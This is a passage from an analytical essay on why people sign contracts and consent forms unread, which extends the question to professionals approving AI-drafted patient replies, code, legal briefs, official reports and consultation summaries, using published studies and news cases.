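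McDonald and Cranor converted the hours into money by valuing time at home at a quarter of the average wage ($4.48 an hour) and time at work at twice the wage ($35.86), because employers also pay overheads. They estimated the cost at $3,534 a year per person and $781 billion a year for the country. About 79% of the cost per person comes from the third of policies that people would read at work. If all the reading were valued at the home rate, the cost would be about $1,090 a year per person.

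The number of sites is the weakest input. The audience figures covered only a month, and McDonald and Cranor extended them to a year by assuming that people return to the same sites from month to month about as often as they do from week to week. Their estimate of 244 hours a year was still being cited nine years later, when Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, quoted Cranor as saying that she does not spend that long reading policies, even though she studies them. Policies have also become longer. With the same number of sites and the average of 4,191 words that Wagner found in 2021, the total would be about 429 hours.

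These totals explain why nobody reads every policy, but not why people skip a particular one. By the same method, reading a 10-minute policy at home costs only 75 cents, so someone who shares sensitive data with a site could easily find its policy worth reading.

Reading time may also understate the effort of understanding a policy. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies and asked them five questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. For the three policies of around 2,500 words, the median times were 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice the time needed to read them straight through. The policies ranged from 928 to 6,329 words, but the median times ranged only from 18 to 26 minutes. Finding and understanding an answer took most people a long time even in a short policy, so shortening a policy may reduce the effort much less than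 the inequality implies.

### Whether a few readers protect everyone else

If reading a contract is rarely worth the effort, most people will sign unread, and companies could fill their contracts with bad terms. Schwartz and Wilde argued in 1979 that a large enough informed minority can prevent this, because the company loses more from readers who refuse bad terms than it gains from everyone else.

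A simplified version shows how many readers "enough" is. Suppose a company earns a margin m on each sale with fair terms, and a bad term would bring in an extra g from each buyer. If a share r of buyers read the terms and walk away, the bad term earns (1 − r) × (m + g) per potential buyer, compared with m for the fair one. Fair terms are more profitable when

r > g ÷ (m + g)

If a company earns $20 per sale and a bad term adds $5, including the term loses money only if more than 20% of buyers read it and walk away. According to Bakos and colleagues, Schwartz and Wilde's own example required a share of 20 to 30%.

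Bakos and colleagues found that at most 0.17% of the software shoppers they tracked opened the licence. In the simplified model, with a $20 margin per sale, that many readers could deter only terms worth less than about 3 cents a customer to the seller. Their most generous estimate of readership, 1.37%, would raise this to 28 cents. They also estimated the cost of offering one favourable term, maintenance and support, and concluded that software companies would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it. This would probably hold even if readers were 10 to 100 times as common.

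Schwartz and Wilde had assumed that most markets contain a significant number of informed consumers. Their evidence included a study of a US law on disclosing loan costs, in which 14% of families knew their interest rate accurately before the law and 21% afterwards. Bakos and colleagues object that these families were describing loans they already had, and that the interest rate is a price, which people notice far more than other terms.

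The informed-minority theory also has an internal problem. If readers did keep terms fair, they would be less likely to find a bad clause and would have less reason to read. Each reader would also be spending their own time on a benefit that everyone shares, so the informed minority would tend to shrink.

The fact that few people read software licences does not prove that the licences are unfair, because companies may also worry about their reputation. Plaut and Bartlett describe a change to Facebook's terms that let the company keep using posts people had deleted. Users seem to have missed the change until a consumer blog publicised it, and then more than 38,000 people joined a protest group. A single reader with an audience may put more pressure on a company than scattered shoppers who quietly leave.

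### The terms people don't expect

Thirty-five years after his article with Wilde, Alan Schwartz returned to unread contracts with Ayres in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*. They argue that not reading is harmless where people already have a fair idea of the terms. People learn about contracts from friends, earlier purchases and visits to the seller. Someone buying a new car knows without reading the warranty that it will expire and that an authorised dealer must do the repairs. The same person may not expect a mortgage to include a penalty for early repayment or a requirement that any lawsuit take place in a distant court.

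Ayres and Schwartz use "term optimism" for the harmful cases, where a consumer expects better terms than the contract contains. They propose that large sellers regularly survey their customers about the terms they expect. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would be enforceable even if the seller buried it in the text. A seller could enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only by listing it in a standard warning box, with the terms that matter most to consumers first. Expected terms could not go in the box, because they would crowd out the unexpected ones.

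The proposal would reduce the time reading takes and increase its expected benefit, because a short box takes seconds to read and contains only clauses that are likely to surprise people. In a trial on Facebook's terms, Ayres and Schwartz found that users correctly judged many provisions they had not read and were too optimistic about a few. Plaut and Bartlett found a more worrying misunderstanding. Of the 182 students they studied, 61% said that online agreements do not let companies collect and share information about them, although such agreements commonly do.

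The warning box would work only if people read it and responded. The British trials of online terms suggest that people would learn more about the clauses it listed. But in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment, presenting a privacy notice as a warning label hardly changed what people understood or agreed to share.

People also can't respond to a benefit they don't know about. Ayres and Schwartz describe how the software company PC Pitstop included a clause in its licence offering a possible payment to anyone who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000. The reward was worth far more than the effort of reading, but users had no reason to expect it.

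### What people say about why they don't read

Surveys can test whether people think this way. In the first of their two studies, Plaut and Bartlett showed 182 students a printout of the iTunes terms and asked them to explain how they usually deal with such agreements. Of these, 147 said they usually clicked through, scrolled or looked at headings without really reading. Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses sorted their answers by the reasons given, and one answer could count under several reasons.

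| Reason | Share of the 147 non-readers | Part of the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Too long or time-consuming | Nearly a third | Higher cost |
| All the same | About 30% | Lower chance of finding anything new |
| No choice but to accept | Nearly a fifth | Less to gain from a discovery |
| Irrelevant to them | 19% | Lower chance that a clause matters |
| Indifference | 19% | Unclear |
| The seller's reputation | Nearly 13% | Lower chance of bad terms |

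Most of these reasons fit the cost-benefit account, and several concern the benefit of reading, which a shorter text does not change. Very few students said the agreements were incomprehensible, though Plaut and Bartlett note that people without a college education might say so more often. The students were also explaining their habits after the fact, and "It's too long" is an easy and respectable answer for someone who has never thought about the question.

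Hardly anyone said that they skipped the terms because a court would not enforce them. On average, non-readers put the likelihood of enforcement at about 56%, and readers put it at 75%. Wilkinson-Ryan told 100 people about a man who activated a credit card without reading the contract and then discovered a $5 fee for paying his bill online. When the contract was 2 pages long, 76% thought it reasonable to expect him to read it, but only 34% did when it was 15 pages long. Yet 86% and 82%, respectively, agreed that he had consented to the fee. Most people therefore seem to excuse others for not reading a long contract but still think that it binds them.

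### Claimed and measured reading

People's accounts of how much they read are less reliable than the reasons they give for not reading. In a 2015 survey of 1,000 American adults by the legal information website FindLaw, 22% said they read every word of online agreements and understood them thoroughly, 24% said they read most of the text, 34% that they skimmed it and 20% that they ignored it. FindLaw's 2011 survey had similar results.

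FindLaw's 22% is about 130 times the highest access rate among retail software shoppers. The figures are not strictly comparable, because FindLaw's respondents may have been thinking of agreements that appear on screen without a link. But the European Commission's shoppers had the terms on screen, and those who claimed to have read all of the long version spent just over two minutes on four pages. Most of FindLaw's 22% probably read far less than they said.

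People may report reading agreements less carefully when they have just faced a real one. After registering on Plaut and Bartlett's music site, no student said they usually read such terms carefully, and 7% said they read them "somewhat carefully".

Wilkinson-Ryan asked 120 people from an online survey panel to predict how much of three contracts they would read closely enough to get the gist, and how much the average consumer would read.

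| Contract | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card, 3 pages | 65% in 10.6 minutes | 33% in 6.1 minutes |
| Home computer, 6 pages | 57% in 12.4 minutes | 31% in 6.8 minutes |
| Car warranty, 20 small pages | 55% in 14.2 minutes | 44% in 11.6 minutes |

If the panel resembled ordinary consumers, the two columns should roughly match, because the average person cannot read twice as much as the average consumer. But people who sign up to answer questionnaires may be more patient readers, and nobody measured what they read. Even their predictions for other people look high, since the median software shopper who opened a licence stayed long enough to read about 5% of it.

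Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people find it easier to blame others for signing unread because they believe they would have read the contract themselves. This confidence also makes surveys a poor guide to whether a shorter document would get more people to read it.

### Does the theory fit the experiments on length?

If people weighed a whole text before starting, as Nadia did, shortening it should make many more of them read it. The experiments only partly support this. More of the Commission's shoppers said they finished the shortest terms, and a "5 min read" tag doubled the share who opened a link. But the shorter form in the Japanese genetic study did not significantly increase reading, and people spent about 35 seconds on research consent forms whatever their length.

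The results make more sense if people decide whether to continue as they read. Someone who values time at 10 cents a minute keeps reading as long as the next minute, or about 238 words, seems worth more than 10 cents. If the opening looks like every other contract, the reader stops, however many pages remain. Total length then matters only when people see it before they start, as with the tag, or when the text ends before they would have given up.

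A summary also puts more useful information into each sentence, which gives people a reason to keep reading. This could explain why the typical student on the music site spent longer on the summary than on the full terms when the accompanying note gave no other reason to read.

This version can explain almost any result after the fact. If reading time rises, the text seemed more useful, and if it falls, people finished sooner. A proper test has to measure people's beliefs separately from their reading time. Plaut and Bartlett tried to do this by asking students whether each note had changed how they saw the terms. The notes about legal rights and about being able to modify the terms changed students' views in the intended direction, and both increased reading time.

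The note saying the terms were unusual had the largest effect on reading time but no significant effect on how unusual students later judged the terms to be. Students made that judgment after seeing the terms, which were nearly the same as iTunes's, so their answers don't show what they believed when they began to read.

Some results also suggest that non-readers respond to costs and benefits. The summary and the chance to modify the terms increased reading time mainly among students who said they did not usually read such agreements, as one would expect if they normally skip the terms because reading isn't worth it. However, the result for modification was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), and the students described their usual habits after using the site, so the visit may have affected their answers.

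The prediction about stakes is largely untested, because the experiments on length kept the stakes the same for everyone. A direct test would give people the same text for a free trial and for a two-year contract and compare how long they read.

### Habit and trust

Böhme and Köpsell's consent dialogs suggested that people have learned to accept anything that looks like a licence screen. If so, people never weigh the costs and benefits of a particular text. Plaut and Bartlett's survey is some evidence against this. Students who saw more online agreements were no less likely to read them, and neither were students who scored low on mindfulness (how much attention people pay to what they are doing). But the survey included only about 36 readers, and nearly all the students had seen many agreements, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

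Cost-benefit reasoning can also lead to a habit of not reading. Even deciding whether to read a policy takes time. At one minute each, deciding on the 1,462 policies in McDonald and Cranor's estimate would take about 24 hours a year, so it is reasonable to adopt a rule of never reading. But people who follow this rule also skip the occasional contract that deserves attention. The notes on the music site show that people can break the rule when something prompts them.

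The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential American summary of contract law quoted by Wilkinson-Ryan, attributes signing unread to trust. Customers rely on the good faith of the business and on the assumption that people like them regularly accept similar terms. Trust lowers p in the inequality, so it can be part of the cost-benefit account. It is a rival explanation when people sign out of loyalty or politeness, without any view about what the text contains.

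There is only weak evidence for or against the idea that trust leads people to skip the terms. In Plaut and Bartlett's survey, students who were more trusting of people, businesses or the internet were no more likely to skip them. Readers mentioned the seller's reputation more often than non-readers did (38%, compared with 13%). Telling students that Google owned the music site did not significantly change how long they read, but it also did not make them rate the site as more reputable, so the experiment did not test whether fewer people read the terms of a more trusted company.

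## Approving long or machine-written texts when reading is part of the job

A shopper who skips the terms mostly risks their own money. Doctors who send a reply to a patient, engineers who approve a colleague's code and officials who accept a consultant's report are accountable to other people for what the text contains, and their employers pay for their reading time. On the cost-benefit account, they should read much more than shoppers do. But a missed error often harms someone else, such as the patient, and professionals usually have a queue of texts, so time spent on one delays the next. Language models lengthen the queue because they write a draft in seconds but don't make checking it any faster.

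### Doctors and AI-drafted replies to patients

Some health systems use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages in an online portal, which a clinician can then send, edit or replace. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such drafts and asked physicians to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and that they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

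If 50 of every 1,000 drafts contained such an error, reviewers with that catch rate would miss 33 to 38 of the 50. The physicians were tested with no real patient waiting for an answer, which may have made them less careful than usual. But errors are probably rarer in practice than in a test that plants them, and reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

Clinic records suggest that clinicians don't automatically approve AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%, although it rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers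 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots also used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

The time savings were also small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per reply. If that was 7% of the total, a reply took nearly five minutes, and clinicians who approved drafts unread would have saved much more than 20 seconds.

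However, clinicians can edit a draft without checking it, for example by shortening the text and softening its tone but leaving a wrong dose in place. The logs record how often clinicians used the drafts, and the experiment recorded which errors they caught, so both results can be true. Clinicians may reject most drafts for their length or style and still miss most of the factual errors in the ones they keep.

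Review works better for some machine-written texts. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often garbles words visibly, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. Clinicians reviewing a note also know what was said in the consultation, while those answering a portal message may have to look up the patient's records. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

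### Engineers who approve code

Software companies keep better records of approval than hospitals do. An engineer proposes a change to shared code by submitting a pull request, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. The system logs who reviewed the change, whether they commented and how long the review took.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

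| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Received at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Received a review with a human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Received an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

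If the earlier shares applied when the growth began, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review and 39 had a human comment. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 had a human comment. The share with a human comment fell, but people were commenting on more pull requests in total. Over the same period, the number with no human review grew ninefold.

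Late in the period, the company adopted a policy of sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review doesn't always mean that someone neglected their job. An approval without comments is also ambiguous, like the silence of the students who accepted NameDrop's terms. The reviewer may have read every line and had nothing to say, or may not have opened the file.

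He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have skipped reviewing code because a machine wrote it. Human review became rarer for all code as the volume rose.

### What steady merge and revert rates can show

There was no sign in the reverts or later bug fixes that less review let more bad code into the product. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which developers use to undo faulty changes, fell slightly, and that share did not rise among developers who adopted AI. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change.

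The merge rate says little about the quality of the review, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate whether the code is good or bad. Reverts are more informative, since they happen after approval. But they depend on several things at once:

share of changes reverted = share with a serious defect × share of those defects that review misses × share of missed defects that someone later undoes

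Suppose that 10% of changes have a serious defect, reviewers miss 40% of these, and developers later revert half of the ones missed. Then 2% of all changes are reverted. If reviewers miss 80% but developers revert only a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%. Developers might revert a smaller share if fewer people know the code well enough to notice a defect, or if they patch defects instead of reverting the change. The rate could also stay steady if automated reviewers caught the defects that people used to catch, or if human reviewers had never caught many.

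He and colleagues treat the steady rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out harm that takes longer to appear. Reverts don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. Because a revert comes after the change it undoes, the company's growing output also lowers the share of changes that are reverted. The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may have seen smaller changes.

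### Code review in public projects

Public projects show similar strains, though the size of the effect depends on the comparison. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and three colleagues analysed pull requests to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, 61% received no review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%.

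That comparison is unfair to AI because many of the projects had little review of any kind. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones had no review. A person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

In the shared projects, automated agents dominated the reviews of AI-written changes. Among reviewed changes, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones, against 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error. Excluding those and commands to other automated systems, people left about 43 comments per 100 AI-written changes and 74 per 100 human-written ones. Even these counts overstate how closely people reviewed the changes, because Duma and colleagues put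 "thanks" and "looks good to me" in the same category as detailed criticism.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it.

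People who ran whole fleets of AI agents had the lowest review rates. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed group of repositories that stayed active throughout. But the rate for the same people was only about 50% in early 2024, before these agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who chose to run fleets. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code over the period, which the paper takes as a sign of reduced attention.

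### Whether people read machine-written work more carefully

Reviewers may be more suspicious of AI-written work without checking it differently, so their suspicion might not make up for the extra volume. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than those written by people. They described much the same checks for both, though the survey relied on their own accounts and did not observe their reviews.

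Some records do show extra effort in reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled changes got about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The extra time doesn't necessarily mean more careful review, because it includes time a change spent waiting for somebody to return to it. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of developers who often used AI said that it had not reduced the time they spent on code review.

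These findings are compatible if reviewers work harder on the AI-written changes they look at but can't look at all of them. Average effort per reviewed change would then rise while the share of changes reviewed falls, so neither figure alone shows the effect of AI on scrutiny.

Outside software, people's judgments of a text depend partly on whether it is labeled as written by AI or a person. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that telling experts whether a scientific text came from AI or a person changed how many edits they made. It also cites an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators preferred identical texts when they were labeled as human-written. Distrust of text labeled as AI-written might lead an approver to grade it harshly without checking its claims or finding its errors.

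### Lawyers and invented cases

American lawyers are responsible for the contents of the documents they file in court, and courts have sanctioned a number of them for citing cases that an AI had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in early cases repeatedly claimed that they did not know an AI could fabricate material, or that they had thought of it as a legal database. Such ignorance has been harder to excuse since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state bars told lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients.

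Some of these lawyers may have read every word they filed. An invented case has a name, a court and a year, just like a real one, so rereading the sentence that cites it won't reveal that it is false. A person who reads and understands a consumer contract knows what they are agreeing to, but someone also has to compare a machine-written argument with its sources, which takes far longer than reading it. A 5,000-word brief takes about 21 minutes to read. If it cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to look up and check, the checking takes another five hours. A lawyer whose time record shows an hour on the brief had time to read it but not to check every case.

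Checking that a cited case exists doesn't show that it supports the argument. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said that AI tools from the established legal databases cite real cases for principles the cases don't contain. In this defender's hypothetical example, a lawyer asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, and the tool answers that the courts are split and cites a case. Only someone who reads the case discovers that the claim isn't in it.

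Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a reviewer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. A New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings ignore appellate decisions that bind the court.

The physicians who caught omissions about as often as false statements seem to contradict this argument. But their task was easier in one respect, because a patient's message shows what the reply should address, so a doctor can notice an unanswered question. Someone reading a brief has no such guide. The argument therefore applies best when readers have nothing to compare the text with, and less well when the source material is short and close at hand.

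### Approving a text with an AI assistant

Someone with too much to read can ask another AI to summarise a document or look for problems in it. The company where He and colleagues work did this with code on a large scale. How well it works depends on the kind of error the AI has to find.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as checkers of clinical notes. The researchers took transcripts of acted, simulated or fictional consultations and notes with no known errors. They made 293 flawed versions of the notes with one fact missing and 202 with something added or altered. A language model received the transcript and a note, and judged the note.

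One measure was how often the checker gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean version, counting ties as half, so that guessing scores 50%. With one typical prompt, the checker scored 89.5% for added or altered content and 58.5% for missing content. None of the researchers' eight initial setups scored above 63.4% on omissions. A model from a second company had the same weakness, scoring 96.1% for added or altered content and 68.3% for missing content with the typical prompt.

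A doctor normally sees one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The useful measures are therefore how often the checker flags a note that lacks a fact and how often it flags a good one.

| Checker | Flagged notes with a missing fact | Flagged clean notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring prompt, first model | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Typical scoring prompt, second model | 19.9% | 2.1% |
| Lists the transcript's facts, then looks for each in the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
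| Prompt improved by an automated search, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose that 20 of every 100 notes lack an important fact. The best checker flags about 7 of them and about 5 of the other 80. Of the 88 notes it doesn't flag, nearly 13 lack an important fact. When this checker flags nothing, a doctor can therefore lower the estimated chance of an omission from 20% to about 14%. With the weakest checker in the table, the estimate barely changes.

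Asking the model to be more thorough didn't make it better at telling flawed texts from correct ones. The researchers told it to check completeness as well as accuracy on a separate set of texts that physicians had labelled. It flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%.

Making the checker list the facts first helped. In the third method, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another looks for each fact in the note. *From Process to Evidence* said a person would have to redo the work, and this method comes close to doing that by machine. It needs the source material, so a user who gives the assistant only the finished text can't use it.

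The notes were short, models had created the errors, and the consultations did not involve real patients. The checkers also had to find one missing fact, whereas a long text may leave out a whole line of argument. The results are therefore better evidence of which kind of error checkers tend to miss than of how often an assistant would miss something elsewhere.

The tests measured the assistant alone, and in practice the result depends on how the approver responds to it. If a person catches 30% of omissions, the assistant catches 37%, and their misses are independent, together they catch about 56%. But if the person stops looking once the assistant reports no problems, the pair catch only the assistant's 37%, little more than the person would have caught alone. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying too much on automated output, which includes failing to notice what the machine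 missed. The summary table in one British trial of online terms may also have led people to stop reading.

### Official reports with invented references

Some failures have become public because the errors were easy for outsiders to check. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The department published the 237-page report on 4 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media that it was full of fabricated references. Correspondence the department released includes a media enquiry that passes on a welfare academic's concerns and lists works the report attributed to Lisa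 Burton Crawford.

Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and paid back part of its fee. In the revised version, it disclosed that a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, had helped produce the report. The disclosure doesn't show which passages came from the system, though invented papers and a made-up quotation from a court judgment are typical of its mistakes.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its education plan, the Education Accord, on 28 August 2025. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced 110 "calls to transformation" for the next ten years. Within about two weeks, journalists had found at least 15 citations in the plan to documents that do not exist. One was to a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, that the National Film Board never made, according to a CBC account excerpted by Price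 (2025) in *Canada*.

It is less clear how the false citations got into the accord. The two professors who led the work told CBC that they did not know and could only assume it happened within government. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the education department later called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable. This confirms that AI was used, but not who used it or when. A new party had come to power since the accord's release, so the officials who made the admission no longer answered to the ministers who had published it.

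If the professors are right, the text changed after they had finished with it. People sign off on the version they saw, and a report that passes between authors, editors and officials can be published in a version that none of them has read in full.

| | Pages | Cost | Reading time at an assumed 300 words a page | Who found the errors | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review for Australia | 237 | $290,000 | 5 hours | An outside academic | Confirmed by Deloitte |
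| Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord | 418 | $755,000 | 9 hours | Journalists | Confirmed by the education department |

Both clients had the money to pay someone to read for a day. But reading alone might not have helped them, just as it didn't help the lawyers, because someone had to look up the references. In both cases, people outside the organisations responsible did that.

According to Fortune, Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the province's education minister at the time said much the same about the accord. That can be true if the writers reached their conclusions on other grounds and added references afterwards. But then the references played no part in the conclusions, and a reader who trusted a recommendation because of the research cited for it was misled. Checking the claim means tracing each recommendation to the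 evidence behind it, which a corrected list of references doesn't do.

Deloitte wrote the province's plan for hiring health workers for $1.6 million, and The Independent found that it cites at least four sources that do not exist. CTV News reports that one was an article on the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally. This case has a closer link to a government decision, because the plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring.

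These cases show that sign-off can fail even when reading is somebody's job, but not how often. Nobody knows how many official reports passed through the same offices with sound references, or how many contain errors that no one has looked for. Invented citations are also overrepresented among the known failures, because anyone with a library catalogue can expose them, while a misread study or a missing objection may never be noticed. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to check every reference in a random sample of official reports.

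### A clause on pages 278 and 279

Legislators routinely approve long texts, sometimes without knowing everything in them. On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, The Daily Beast reports. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, but wrote on X on 3 June that she had not known about the clause on pages 278 and 279 and would have voted no if she had, according to the Washington Examiner.

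Greene gave several reasons. FOX 13's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* reports that she had trusted her Republican colleagues. The Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill* quotes her telling reporters that members get the full text very close to the vote. At a 5 June hearing covered by MeriTalk, she said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security.

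Her reasons resemble those of ordinary signers. She relied on the people who wrote the text and expected it to cover familiar subjects, which is close to what Ayres and Schwartz call term optimism. Unlike a shopper, though, she also had a deadline she did not set. A member who started at page 1 would have had to read 277 pages before reaching the clause. Reading in order under such a deadline is a poor way to find an unexpected provision, and a list of the bill's unusual clauses might have helped her more.

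Greene's case also differs from the consumer experiments because she said reading the bill would have changed her vote, and the vote was close. Critics in the other party replied that reading bills is the job. It is unknown how many other members missed the clause. Legislators who dislike a provision after the vote have a reason to admit they didn't read it, while those who like it or don't care can stay silent.

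## What the evidence predicts for long machine-generated recommendation reports

Governments have begun to use language models to write up what thousands of people say in public consultations, and the people who approve the report may be among the contributors. The organisers of two such projects have published satisfaction surveys and timings of small checks, but these don't measure how much of a whole report its approvers read. Any prediction has to come from evidence on terms of service, consent forms and professional review, adjusted for how those cases differ.

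### Reports from Kentucky, Scotland and Brussels

In early 2025, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county submitted 3,940 ideas for changes over the next 25 years and cast more than a million votes on each other's ideas, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050 findings revealed* (2025). Google's Jigsaw unit had built Sensemaker, which uses Gemini models to sort such ideas into topics and summarise them. Its report on Bowling Green covered 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

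The length of a Sensemaker report depends on the number of ideas. Jigsaw (2024) estimated that summarising 1,000 statements produces 7,500 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 5,600 words. At that rate, 3,940 ideas would produce about 22,000 words. The readable part is probably shorter, because some of the output is intermediate summaries that readers never see.

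Nobody had to sign off the Sensemaker report. About 100 volunteers, in eight groups on topics such as housing and public health, reviewed the findings and wrote recommendations. A consultancy, InnoEngine, then combined these into nine priority initiatives with guidance from a steering committee. The result, BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), has roughly 14,000 words, about an hour's reading. The project presented it to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, on 30 April 2026, and it is now the basis for a new comprehensive plan, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

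The British government's tool, Consult, divides the work into smaller approvals. It drafts a list of themes for each consultation question and labels every response with the themes it contains. For a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, four officials revised the theme lists over several rounds until they all agreed. Six reviewers then checked the labels one response at a time. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a description by the department responsible for the tool, it makes no policy decisions, and officials use its output to draft the consultation report.

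For comparison, people write the recommendations of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss an issue and make proposals. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that assemblies often forward only decisions that more than 75% of members support. Members can therefore reject one proposal and keep the others.

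### What the organisers measured

After the Bowling Green consultation, Jigsaw surveyed residents and local leaders on subjects such as their satisfaction and whether they felt heard. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* does not list reading the report among those subjects. Of the leaders surveyed, 90% said they understood better what the community wanted. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* adds that 83% of residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. Both figures come from the company that supplied the technology, and someone could hold either opinion after reading one page.

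*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring reading by recording how long reviewers took to move from one response to the next. The median was 23 seconds. The last column below gives the expected reading time for an average-length response at 238 words a minute.

| Time the reviewer took | Average length of response | Expected reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 12 words | 3 seconds |
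| 5 to 10 seconds | 20 words | 5 seconds |
| 20 to 30 seconds | 48 words | 12 seconds |
| 40 to 60 seconds | 90 words | 23 seconds |
| Over 60 seconds | 138 words | 35 seconds |

Reviewers generally took enough time to read each response, and they took longer over longer ones. They did not have much time to spare, because they also had to compare the response with its labels and make changes. No group of ordinary signers in the studies of online terms came close to taking enough time to read the terms. The reviewers probably did better because each approval covered only a few dozen words. The timings are for single responses and do not show how anyone read the finished consultation report.

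### Which conditions carry over

A signer's situation with a machine-generated recommendation report resembles a clickwrap agreement in some ways and differs in others.

| Condition | Terms and consent forms | Machine-generated recommendation report | Likely effect on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Often 1,000 to 8,000 words | 14,000 words or more | Signers read a smaller share |
| Ease of approval | One click or signature | One click, vote or email | Less |
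| Trust in the sender | A known company or a doctor | A council, employer or colleague | Probably less |
| Repetition | New terms at every sign-up | A new report for every meeting | Less |
| Changing the text | Almost never possible | Often possible before the vote | More |
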